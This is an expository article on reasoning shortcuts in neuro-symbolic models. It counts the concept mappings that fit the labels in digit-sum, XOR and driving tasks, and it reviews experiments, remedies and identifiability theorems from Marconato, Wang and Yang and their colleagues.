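The value of f(4) can be any digit from 0 to 9, and f(5) is then 9 − f(4), which gives ten possibilities. The value of f(3) can be anything from 0 to 5, and f(2) is then 5 − f(3), which gives six. The two choices are independent, so there are 10 × 6 = 60 valid assignments, of which one is correct and 59 are shortcuts.

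Some of these shortcuts collapse two digits. No assignment can give 4 and 5 the same name, because two equal digits cannot add up to 9, and the same goes for 3 and 2. A collapse must therefore involve one digit from each sum. The first sum uses one of the pairs {0, 9}, {1, 8}, {2, 7}, {3, 6} and {4, 5}, and the second uses {0, 5}, {1, 4} or {2, 3}. Out of the 15 ways of combining these pairs, six share a digit:

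- {0, 5} shares a digit with {0, 9} and with {4, 5}
- {1, 4} shares a digit with {1, 8} and with {4, 5}
- {2, 3} shares a digit with {2, 7} and with {3, 6}

Each pair can be in either order, so every combination gives four assignments. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 assignments with a collapse and 36 without one. One of the 36 is the correct assignment, and the other 35 are shortcuts that keep all four digits distinct but mislabel some or all of them.

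Adding 5 + 5 = 10 to the training data forces f(5) to be 5 and therefore f(4) to be 4, but six assignments remain because f(3) and f(2) are not yet fixed. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 instead also leaves six, since f(3) must then be one less than f(4), and f(4) can be anything from 1 to 6. With both extra sums, f(5) = 5 gives f(4) = 4 and f(3) = 3, and the original second sum gives f(2) = 2, so only the intended assignment is left.

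This count covers only the four digits in the training data. The other six never appear, so the network can give each of them any of ten names without affecting a single label. Including them multiplies the total by 10⁶, from 60 valid assignments to 60 million. With the two extra sums, the total is still a million. All of these assignments are correct on the four training digits, and only one is also correct on the other six.

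### Four things that change the count

The formula depends on four things, which Marconato and colleagues treat as the root causes of reasoning shortcuts. The knowledge determines β, the training data determine the support, the training objective determines the condition in braces, and the architecture of the extractor determines which maps belong to 𝒜.

A task based on exclusive or (XOR) shows how each of them works. The concepts are two bits, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore have the label 0, and the other two have the label 1. If the extractor can learn any map and the training data contain all four combinations, it can map each one to either of the two combinations with the right label. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 valid maps, as calculated in the overview. Each later row in the table changes only one thing.

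| Version of the task | Valid maps | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit XOR, all combinations in training, any map learnable | 16 | 15 |
| Knowledge: the label is the sum of the bits (0, 1 or 2) | 4 | 3 |
| Support: (1, 1) never occurs in training | 32 | 31 |
| Objective: different combinations must also get different concepts | 4 | 3 |
| Extractor: the network reads each bit from its own image | 2 | 1 |

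Addition is more informative than XOR because it separates (0, 0) from (1, 1), although (0, 1) and (1, 0) still share a label. Leaving (1, 1) out of the training data increases the number of shortcuts because the network can then map that combination to any of the four vectors. With XOR, a network that reads each bit separately has only one shortcut left, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This leaves the label unchanged because flipping both bits does not change whether they are equal. If the label is the sum, such a network has no shortcuts.

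Remedies for reasoning shortcuts can change any of these four factors. In the formula, they add a condition on α or remove maps from 𝒜.

### Why collapse is so common

When the extractor is unrestricted, most shortcuts map several concept vectors to the same one. Such an extractor sees the whole input at once and can predict all the concepts together. Given pairs of digits that add up to 2 or 3, for example, it can always output 2 as the first digit and 0 or 1 as the second, depending on the sum. Marconato and colleagues gave this example in an appendix to explain why their own networks process each digit separately.

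Suppose M concept vectors lead to the same label and all occur in the training data. The network can map each one to any of the M without changing the label, so there are Mᴹ possible remappings. Only M! of these keep the vectors distinct, because each vector must then go to a different place. That is half of the remappings when M = 2, but only about 1 in 160 when M = 7.

For several labels, the total is the product of the counts for each label. Two-bit XOR has two labels with two vectors each, which gives the 16 maps from before. Only 2! × 2! = 4 of them keep all the vectors distinct. These are the correct map and three that swap vectors with the same label. The other 12 send at least two vectors to the same one.

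The proportion of collapses grows quickly when one label covers many situations. In the version of the driving task that Marconato and colleagues analyse in their overview, the vehicle may go only if there is a green light and neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Of the eight possible concept vectors, one means "go" and seven mean "stop", which gives 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543 valid maps. Only 7! = 5,040 of these, or 0.6%, keep all the vectors distinct, and the other 818,503 merge at least two. In an extreme case, a map sends every stopping scene to "pedestrian only", and the vehicle still stops whenever it should.

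In full MNIST-Add, the number of digit pairs for each sum rises from one (for 0) to ten (for 9) and falls back to one (for 18). The same calculation gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ valid maps, of which about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ keep all 100 pairs distinct. A shared classifier that reads each digit separately leaves only one valid map, because the training data include 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and so on up to 9 + 9 = 18, and each of these sums then fixes one digit.

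But a network that reads each object separately can still collapse concepts if the rules or the data are weak. In CLE4EVR, the same network classifies each object on its own, and the labels only require it to give different names to the two colours in each task. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to do this in each task, so over five tasks there are 90⁵, or about 5.9 billion, valid ways to name the ten colours. Only 10! = 3,628,800 of these, about 0.06%, give every colour its own name. These would all have remained valid even if all the colours had appeared together, because a rule that only checks whether colours are the same cannot determine which name belongs to which colour.

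These figures describe which maps the labels allow, not how likely training is to produce each one. Training gradually changes a particular network, so the result depends on the starting point, the architecture and what the images look like. In MNAdd-Shortcut, for example, the equations have six solutions in whole digits, one for each value of f(4) from 4 to 9. The solution with f(4) = 4 is correct. Those with f(4) from 5 to 8 collapse at least two of the even digits, and only f(4) = 9 gives the even digits five distinct wrong names. A shortcut chosen at random would collapse even digits four times out of five, but the network often learned f(4) = 9, apparently because a handwritten 4 resembles a 9.

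For the same reason, a small count is not necessarily reassuring. The XOR task with separately read bits has a single shortcut, but the labels fit the flipped reading as well as the correct one, so the network may learn the correct one little more than half the time. It could do better on a task with millions of shortcuts if the images happened to favour the right concepts.

### Mixtures of shortcuts

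The count covers only deterministic maps, but a network can also be uncertain. For a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, it might assign probability 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". Both lead to "stop", so the label still has probability 1. This remapping is a mixture of the correct map and a shortcut. Any other split between the two would do equally well, so a single deterministic shortcut creates infinitely many optimal mixtures.

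For predictors based on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, Marconato and colleagues proved that every solution with the highest likelihood is a mixture of deterministic ones, under the assumptions above. This follows from the theorem on continual learning. An optimal network gives probability only to concept vectors with the correct label. Randomly drawing one of these vectors for each ground-truth combination, using the network's probabilities, produces a deterministic map that gives every label correctly. That map is either the identity or one of the shortcuts in the count. Averaging over all possible draws recovers the original network's remapping.

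If the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, the identity is the only map left to mix, so a probabilistic predictor that reaches the highest likelihood must have the right concepts. The overview extends this guarantee to other inference layers, provided that they never score a mixture of concept vectors with different labels as highly as they score certainty. Probabilistic addition meets this condition. If a network divides its probability between (0, 1) and (0, 2), the sums 1 and 2 share the total, so neither can have probability 1. Whether fuzzy logic meets the condition depends on the choice of operators, which determines how it treats uncertain concepts, so an uncertain remapping can be a shortcut for one architecture but not for another.

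Some networks cannot represent every mixture. DeepProbLog, as Marconato and colleagues use it, predicts each concept independently given the image. To divide its probability equally between "pedestrian only" and "red light only", it would have to give each concept probability 0.5. But then it would also give probability 0.25 to "neither", which means "go", and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. Training would therefore push it towards a more definite answer, right or wrong. It can still be uncertain in other cases. For instance, if it gives "red light" probability 1, it can leave "pedestrian" at 0.5 without changing the probability of "stop".

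The result on mixtures also assumes that each concept vector has a single label. If the same concepts can lead to different labels, as when drivers in identical scenes sometimes turn and sometimes go straight, a model may fit the data best by spreading its probability in a way that no combination of deterministic solutions can reproduce. Marconato and colleagues warn that such solutions may be the only optimal ones. In these tasks, removing all the deterministic shortcuts would not guarantee correct concepts.

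## 2023: Experiments on digit sums and driving scenes, and the first remedies

In their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues also tested whether trained networks learn shortcuts. They trained networks with DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) on several small tasks, and with DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, then compared the learned concepts with the true ones. They repeated this with several remedies, most of which have a known effect on the number of shortcuts, and the results show how much of that effect remains after training.

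### Complete training data

The first experiment ruled out missing data as a cause of wrong concepts, because the training sets for both tasks include every combination of concepts. One task is ordinary MNIST-Add, with all 100 pairs of digits and 42,000 training examples. The other is XOR with three bits, where the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The XOR network receives the three true bits rather than images and outputs three bits, from which the rule computes the label, so it could solve the task by copying its input.

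Marconato and colleagues trained each predictor from different random starting points until they had 30 models with a likelihood of at least 0.95. They then measured what share of these near-optimal models had learned a shortcut.

| Task and extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit XOR, unrestricted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST-Add, unrestricted | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
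| Either task, factorised | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For XOR, this is what the count would suggest. Four combinations of bits lead to each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit all the labels, and only one of them is correct. MNIST-Add has vastly more valid maps, yet one of the 30 DeepProbLog models and about one in six Semantic Loss models learned the right digits, so training does not pick a valid map at random. (The 82.9% cannot be a share of exactly 30 models, but 29 out of 35 would give that figure.)

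The last row shows the effect of a factorised extractor. In the unrestricted version of MNIST-Add, one network takes both images side by side and outputs 20 scores, ten for each digit. In the factorised version, the network takes a single image and outputs ten scores, and the model applies it to each image in turn. The second image then has no influence on how the model reads the first. Formally, α splits into one map per concept:

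α(g₁, …, g_k) = (α₁(g₁), …, α_k(g_k)).

If the same network processes every part, as it does here, all of these maps are identical. This leaves far fewer maps in 𝒜, the set that the counting formula runs over. With three bits, an unrestricted extractor has 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible deterministic maps. An extractor with a separate map for each bit has 64, and one with a single shared map has four.

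Two of those four maps give every bit the same value, so they produce the same label for every input and fail. The third flips every bit. It was the one remaining shortcut in two-bit XOR, but it fails with three bits, which leaves only the correct map. For example, if all three bits are 0, the label is 0, but the flipped reading is (1, 1, 1), which has the label 1. In general, flipping all n bits turns k ones into n − k ones. If n is even, k and n − k are both odd or both even, so the label stays the same, whereas if n is odd, the label always changes.

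Sharing the network matters here because, if each bit had its own network, the model could flip any two of the three bits without changing the label, and three shortcuts would remain.

Factorisation needs no extra labels, but it requires an input that can be divided into one part per concept. The digit-sum inputs are already divided this way because each digit is a separate image, but a dashcam frame is not, because a pedestrian can appear anywhere in it.

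### Biased training data

The second experiment kept the factorised extractor and took away most of the data. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of MNIST-Add with 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd digits. The appendix lists these sums, and counting each of them in both orders gives 16 pairs:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
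| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The even half repeats the first task of MNAdd-Shortcut, where the labels allow six solutions, one for each value of f(4) from 4 to 9. The odd half also has six, one for each value of f(9) from 4 to 9. No sum connects the two halves, so any even solution can go with any odd one, giving 6 × 6 = 36 valid readings, of which one is correct. (The appendix gives 7 × 7, but its equations allow only six solutions in each half.) Within each half, a wrong solution moves every digit up or down by the same amount, so it misreads all five digits.

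Marconato and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score. For a single digit, say 1, precision is the share of images read as 1 that really show a 1, and recall is the share of images showing a 1 that the network reads as 1. F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. They averaged this score over all the digits, or over all the sums in the case of labels. Suppose a network reads every odd digit correctly but also reads each even digit as an odd one, such as 6 as 1 and 4 as 9. Each odd digit then has a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67, while each even digit has an F1 of 0. The average is about 33%, although half the readings are correct.

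Without any further remedy, label F1 was 85.1% for DeepProbLog, 99.3% for the Semantic Loss and 98.1% for LTN, while concept F1 was between 0.1% and 0.3% for all three. These test images contained the same kinds of pairs as the training data, so label F1 barely reflected the problem, especially for the Semantic Loss and LTN. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which tests another remedy on this task, also found that plain LTN's concept accuracy was only 13%.

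The paper's confusion matrices, which record how often the network reads each true digit as each possible digit, show that DeepProbLog and LTN used only three of the ten digits in the runs with the best label scores. The equations have exactly two solutions of this kind, one that uses only 2, 4 and 6 and another that uses only 3, 5 and 7. In the first, the network gets every sum right even though it reads 0 and 5 as 2, reads 1, 2, 6 and 7 as 4, and reads 3, 4, 8 and 9 as 6.

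### Concept labels, reconstruction and entropy

To improve these concepts, Marconato and colleagues tried three additions to the training loss, alone and in combination. One was concept supervision, which rewards the network for predicting annotated concepts correctly. If S is the set of annotated combinations and I the set of annotated concepts, it adds the condition

αᵢ(g) = gᵢ for every g in S and every i in I.

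The number of annotations needed depends on the extractor. In MNIST-EvenOdd with a shared network, annotating two digits is enough in principle, and the experiment annotated 4 and 9. Annotating images of 4 fixes f(4) = 4, which determines f for the other even digits, and annotating images of 9 does the same for the odd digits.

An unrestricted extractor needs many more annotations, because what it learns about one combination may not carry over to another. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derived the counts in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a short paper that preceded the NeurIPS one. If M combinations lead to a label and ν of them have annotations, the label contributes M^(M−ν) valid maps instead of Mᴹ. The required number of annotations therefore grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no concept.

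The second addition was a reconstruction penalty, which needs no labels. A second network, the decoder, tries to redraw the input from the predicted concepts and some extra variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. The penalty is high when the decoder gives the original image a low probability. If the style variables carry no information about the concepts, the penalty reaches its minimum only when

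α(g) ≠ α(g′) for any two different combinations g and g′ in the support.

For three-bit XOR with an unrestricted extractor, the two remedies change the number of valid maps as follows.

| Remedy | Calculation | Valid maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4⁴ × 4⁴ | 65,536 |
| One annotated combination per label | 4³ × 4³ | 4,096 |
| Reconstruction | 4! × 4! | 576 |
| Reconstruction and one annotated combination per label | 3! × 3! | 36 |
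| Reconstruction and three annotated combinations per label | 1! × 1! | 1 |
| All eight combinations annotated | 4⁰ × 4⁰ | 1 |

Reconstruction removes more than 99% of the valid maps, but 575 of the remaining 576 are still wrong. When Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained DeepProbLog on this task with a reconstruction term, it predicted the correct labels and its decoder recovered the input bits, but it had learned one of the 575 maps that get the concepts wrong.

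The tiny digit task, whose only sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, has 59 shortcuts. Of these, 24 give two digits the same label, and 35 give all four digits different labels, but not all the correct ones. A reconstruction penalty, which requires a decoder to redraw each image from only the digit the network assigned to it, rules out the 24 but not the 35. For example, a network that reads 4 as 1, 5 as 8, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right, but a decoder that receives a 1 has no way to determine whether to draw a 3 or a 4. If the network instead reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, the decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives a 4. The decoder can redraw the images equally well under all 35 shortcuts because it learns what each label means from the network's outputs.

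The third addition was the entropy penalty from the DeepProbLog experiments, which encourages the network to use all the values of a concept equally often. Marconato and colleagues list no condition on α for it and call it a heuristic. In MNIST-EvenOdd, it cannot distinguish the correct reading from one that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. Both readings use all ten digits, and if the pairs are equally common, both spread their use just as evenly. An even spread can also be the wrong target if some concepts are rare. Marconato and colleagues think the 2023 method by Li, Liu and colleagues against vacuously satisfied constraints has a similar weakness, because it ends up spreading probability over all the concepts that fit the rules, including unintended ones.

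### Which combinations worked

The table shows average F1 scores in percent over ten runs on MNIST-EvenOdd. All the extractors were factorised. Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings mainly by label F1 on separate validation data, as someone without concept labels would have to.

| Additions to the loss | DeepProbLog labels | DeepProbLog concepts | Semantic Loss labels | Semantic Loss concepts | LTN labels | LTN concepts |
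|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction, entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction, concept labels | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy, concept labels | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
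| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough for any predictor. Combining entropy and concept labels worked for LTN and came close for DeepProbLog, whose results still varied between runs. Adding reconstruction to those two raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 to 96.2% and made it vary much less. Marconato and colleagues regard a concept F1 below about 95% as a typical sign of a shortcut, and by that standard no remedy or combination worked for the Semantic Loss.

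Concept labels alone failed even though annotating 4 and 9 leaves only the correct solution. That guarantee holds only if training fits the annotations, and for two of the predictors it did not. DeepProbLog still misread the annotated 4s and 9s, and LTN still used only three digits. The annotations interfered with LTN's original objective, so Marconato and colleagues gave them a weight of only 0.01. The combined loss had no wrong optimum left, so these failures came from the training process.

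The entropy penalty may have helped by preventing the network from collapsing early onto three digits. If the network still uses many different digits, the annotations for 4 and 9 can determine which solution it learns. By itself, the penalty did not get DeepProbLog to identify the digits correctly. It raised label F1 from 85.1% to 98.1% but left concept F1 at 0.1%, so the model had learned a shortcut that fitted the sums better.

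The Semantic Loss responded differently because a separate neural layer predicts its labels. With concept labels alone, it learned to read 4 and 9 but kept misreading other digits. DeepProbLog adds the digits it predicts, so these misreadings would have made its sums wrong. The extra layer in the Semantic Loss can learn to give the right sum anyway, and label F1 never fell below 99.3%.

Reconstruction performed worse than its theoretical effect on collapses would suggest. It left concept F1 at about zero in all three predictors and reduced label F1 in DeepProbLog and LTN. For those two, the paper's confusion matrices show shortcuts that did not even fit the sums well. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the penalty interfered with learning the labels, and note that it can be hard to minimise in practice, especially for complex inputs.

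The design of the decoder may also have weakened the penalty. It redraws both images together from both digits, so the network can give two digits the same label as long as the other digit in the pair distinguishes them. In one of the 36 valid readings, for instance, the network reads both 0 and 8 as 4. In the training data, 0 appears only with 6, which this network reads as 2, and 8 appears only with 2 and 4, which it reads as 6 and 8. The decoder can therefore use the other digit to determine whether to draw a 0 or an 8. The style variables may also have weakened the penalty, because a decoder that can get a digit's identity from them does not need the concepts. The experiments do not show whether either of these happened. Even a perfect decoder would not have ruled out the complete exchange of even and odd digits.

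### Learning sums and products together

Another way to rule out shortcuts is to train the same extractor on several tasks with different rules. If task t has the inference layer β_t, a valid remapping must satisfy

β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every task t and every g in the support.

The same condition applies to a single task whose knowledge combines all the rules. Marconato and colleagues tested it with MNIST-AddMul, in which a model predicts the sum of two digits, their product or both. The dataset has 1,680 training examples, and its digit pairs are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3.

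The three sums, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4, have two solutions. One is correct, and in the other the network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The products are 0 × 1 = 0, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 3 = 3. Since only 1 × 3 and 3 × 1 give 3, the network must either read 1 and 3 correctly or swap them. It must then read 0 correctly, but it can read 2 as anything, because 2 is only ever multiplied by 0. That leaves eight solutions if the network can read 2 as any of four digits, as the paper's count appears to assume, and 20 if it can read 2 as any of the ten digits.

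Only the correct reading of the digits solves both tasks. The wrong solution for the sums turns 1 × 3 into 0 × 4, which gives 0 instead of 3. The wrong solutions for the products fail on the sums because, once 0 is read correctly, 2 must be read as 2 for 0 + 2 = 2 to hold, and 1 must be read as 1 for 0 + 1 = 1 to hold.

| Training task | DeepProbLog labels | DeepProbLog concepts | Semantic Loss labels | Semantic Loss concepts | LTN labels | LTN concepts |
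|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The errors on the single tasks follow the equations closely. On products, the Semantic Loss and LTN never read the 2 correctly, and DeepProbLog read only the 0 correctly in the run that Marconato and colleagues show. On sums, DeepProbLog and LTN had a label F1 of about two thirds, the score they would get by predicting two of the three sums correctly. Their errors there therefore include ordinary mistakes as well as a shortcut.

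Multi-task learning was the only remedy in these experiments that gave all three predictors good concepts on biased data. It needed no concept labels, and unlike reconstruction it did not reduce label F1. But a second task is easy to find in arithmetic, since anyone who knows the digits can calculate their product. In other fields, someone has to find a task that uses the same concepts in a different way and then collect labels for it. Marconato and colleagues warn that this may be impractical, and that asking an expert for stricter rules on the original task may be too.

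### Driving scenes

On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used only DeepProbLog, because it is the only one of the three predictors that guarantees compliance with the rules. An object detector, pre-trained on ordinary photographs and adapted to driving scenes, turned each frame into 2,048 numerical features. A five-layer network then predicted all 21 concepts from those features. This extractor is not factorised, since every concept depends on the same features.

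The number of valid maps is enormous. For moving forward and stopping, seven concept vectors lead to "move forward", 280 lead to "stop" and one leads to neither. For each of the two turns, seven vectors permit it and 57 do not. Multiplying the counts for all of these gives

7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ × (7⁷ × 57⁵⁷)²,

a number with 904 digits.

Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with two models that learn from concept labels in other ways. The first, by Sawada and Nakamura, predicts the 21 concepts and some additional unnamed ones, then predicts the actions with a learned layer instead of the rules. The second trains the extractor only on concept labels and then applies DeepProbLog's rules without further training. The scores are percentages averaged over the four actions and the 21 concepts.

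| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sawada and Nakamura's model | 70.8 | 62.1 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its label F1 from 71.4% to 68.2%. The entropy penalty alone gave the best label score but closed less than half the gap in concept quality.

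The extractor trained only on concept labels reached a concept F1 of just 60.3%, so many of these concepts are hard to recognise or have unreliable annotations. Shortcuts therefore did not necessarily cause all the errors of the model trained on actions alone, which scored 39.4%. The effect of that training is closer to the difference of about 21 points between the two scores. No model came near the highest possible likelihood, so the formal definition of a shortcut does not strictly apply.

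The confusion matrices give more direct evidence of collapse. Each action has its own matrix, with a row for each true combination of concepts and a column for each predicted one. Entries lie on the diagonal when the concepts are correct, and line up in a single column when the network predicts the same combination for many different scenes. DeepProbLog trained without concept labels produced such a column for some actions, even on its training data, much like the unrestricted extractors in the first experiment. The entropy penalty did not prevent this. With concept labels, the entries moved much closer to the diagonal for every action except turning left.

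Marconato and colleagues attribute this exception to the annotations. In many scenes labelled as allowing a left turn, the concepts that would justify the turn have negative annotations. Positive annotations for these concepts are also rare. According to counts that the paper takes from Xu and colleagues, there are 154 for a left-turn lane, 885 for a green light for turning left and 365 for a car ahead turning left, compared with 6,081, 4,022 and 2,161 for the corresponding right-turn concepts.

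A network that fits these annotations learns to predict that every reason for a left turn is absent, so it assigns the same concepts to scenes with different reasons for turning left. The concept labels therefore reinforce the collapse. They also conflict with the action labels, because the rules allow a left turn only if the network predicts at least one reason for it. This conflict may explain part of the loss in label F1, but Marconato and colleagues report only averages over the four actions.

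## 2023 to 2026: When correct labels guarantee correct concepts

In the 2023 experiments, networks that read each part of the input separately learned no shortcuts on full MNIST-Add or three-bit XOR. The counting theorem explains why, since only the correct map fits every label in those tasks. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, which real networks don't have. After training on a few thousand examples, a network may still get 1% of the sums wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit how many digits the network misreads in that case. Since 2023, researchers have tried to prove such limits and to find conditions for correct concepts that are easier to check than a full count.

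### Repeating one concept

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) studies inputs with k parts, such as the two images in MNIST-Add. One shared network classifies every part, and a known rule derives the label from these classifications. The concept error E is the share of parts that the network misclassifies. The label error L is the share of examples for which its classifications lead to the wrong label.

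Their condition, now usually called k-unambiguity, concerns only inputs whose parts all have the same concept:

β(a, …, a) ≠ β(b, …, b) for any two different concepts a and b.

Digit addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 give ten different sums. Multiplication passes too because the squares of the ten digits all differ. Two-bit XOR fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0. Three-bit XOR passes because three 0s give the label 0 and three 1s give the label 1.

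If the condition holds, then as L approaches zero,

E ≤ constant × L^(1/k).

If it fails, a network can have a label error of 0 and a concept error of 1. The network that flips every bit in two-bit XOR is an example.

The bound follows from considering the case where the network makes the same mistake on all k parts. Let e be the probability that a random part has concept a and the network classifies it as b. If the parts are drawn independently, this happens for all k parts with probability eᵏ. The predicted label is then wrong, because β(a, …, a) and β(b, …, b) differ. So L is at least eᵏ, and e is at most L^(1/k). The constant comes from summing over all possible confusions. With two digits there are 90, since each of the ten digits can be mistaken for nine others, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E ≤ √(90L).

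This is a weak guarantee on its own. A label error of 1% would allow a concept error of up to 95%. Addition has a second useful property, though, which Wang and colleagues call 1-unambiguity. There is at least one position where changing the concept always changes the label. In a sum of two digits, this is true of both positions. The network misreads exactly one of the two images with probability 2E(1 − E), and the sum is then always wrong, so

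2E(1 − E) ≤ L.

For L = 1%, E is therefore either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The earlier bound of 95% rules out the high range, so a network that gets 99% of sums right misreads at most about 0.5% of digits. Two-bit XOR also has the second property, since changing one bit always changes the label. But nothing rules out the high range for XOR, which includes the network that flips every bit. Multiplication is k-unambiguous but lacks the second property, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2, so only the weaker bound applies.

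The difference greatly affects how much data the theory requires. Under k-unambiguity alone, the number of examples the theorem requires to bring the concept error below ε grows with c^(2k−2)/εᵏ, where c is the number of concept values. For ten digits and ε = 5%, this factor is 40,000 with two images per example and 80 million with three. If both conditions hold, the factor is 1/ε, or 20. The full formulas also include constants, logarithms and a measure of how flexible the network is. Weighted sums meet both conditions when the weights are positive. In experiments with these sums, Wang and colleagues report digit accuracy above 98% even with ten images per example, provided the model knew the weights.

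These theorems assume that training directly minimises the number of wrong labels, which is too hard in practice. Wang and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for the Semantic Loss when it includes only the most probable concept vectors. For the sum 2, for instance, the loss might include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but leave out (1, 1) if the network gives a low probability to either image being a 1. Including more vectors lowers the training loss but raises the part of the bound that only more data can reduce.

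### Independent draws

The guarantee covers any distribution of single digits, however uneven, but every example must consist of k independent draws from that distribution, so any digit in the data sometimes appears alongside itself. For example, a digit that makes up 1% of the images forms a pair with itself about once in 10,000 examples.

MNIST-EvenOdd breaks this assumption. None of its 16 pairs repeats a digit, and even digits never appear with odd ones, so the first image carries information about the second. The theorem therefore does not apply, even though the rule is ordinary addition and the same network can read both images. Addition passes the test, but MNIST-EvenOdd still has 35 shortcuts because a k-unambiguous rule can identify the concepts only if the data contain the right combinations. Wang and colleagues leave dependent concepts to future work.

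Wang and colleagues extend the theory to several networks that recognise different kinds of things, under the further assumption that no network is always wrong. To see why this is needed, suppose separate networks read the two images in a sum, and the first image is always a 1 and the second always a 7. If the first network reads 7 and the second reads 1, every sum is correct even though every digit is wrong. The assumption rules this out, and a small set of labelled digits can establish with high probability that it holds.

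The corresponding condition on the rule is that changing one network's answer while the others stay the same always changes the label. The small driving task does not meet this condition, because the car has to stop at a red light whether or not there is a pedestrian.

### Knowledge complexity

The driving models, by contrast, use extractors that see the whole image. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) analysed this unrestricted case in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. As Marconato and colleagues explain in their overview, the analysis measures how much a label reveals about the concepts. The knowledge complexity of a task is the average number of concept vectors that the label rules out:

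KC = Σ p(y) × (number of concept vectors inconsistent with y), summed over all labels y.

In the version of the driving task with one "go" vector and seven "stop" vectors, the label "go" rules out seven vectors, while "stop" rules out only one. If both labels are equally common, the knowledge complexity is

0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.

The maximum is 7, one less than the number of concept vectors, because the correct vector always remains possible. If 90% of the scenes had the label "stop", the value would fall to 1.6. It would reach 7 if every training scene had the label "go", since each label would then identify the concepts exactly. However, the training data would then contain no scenes with a reason to stop.

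Yang and colleagues proved that if the knowledge complexity is below its maximum, some unrestricted extractor has zero label risk and unbounded concept risk. Risk is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label (label risk) or the correct concept vector (concept risk). They call concept risk minus label risk the shortcut risk.

For example, when a scene contains only a pedestrian, the network can give probability 1 − δ to "red light only" and δ to "pedestrian only". Both vectors mean "stop", so the label has probability 1 and zero loss. The concept loss is −log δ, which is about 4.6 for δ = 0.01 and 9.2 for δ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

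The concept risk is unbounded because of the logarithm, so an unbounded risk is not necessarily worse than a high error rate. A network that is slightly less certain of the same wrong concept makes just as many mistakes but has a much lower concept risk. This matters for the remedies that the analysis supports.

### Smoothing and abduction

Concept smoothing keeps the probabilities of the most and least likely concept vectors close together, so the network never gives any vector a probability of 1. Developers can build in a temperature parameter that flattens the network's output distribution, or they can penalize very confident predictions. Yang and colleagues showed that smoothing reduces the shortcut risk.

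If each of the eight vectors in the driving task must have a probability of at least 0.02, the concept loss can never exceed −log 0.02, or about 3.9. But when the scene contains only a pedestrian, the network can still give 0.86 to "red light only" and 0.02 to each of the others, so its most probable answer is as wrong as before. Smoothing also has the drawback that the probability of "go" can never exceed 0.86, because only one vector is consistent with it.

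Marconato and colleagues point out that smoothing prevents deterministic shortcuts but not uncertain ones, which spread probability across several vectors with the same label. Their summary of remedies lists no test of smoothing on digit sums, BDD-OIA or either of its two visual-logic tasks.

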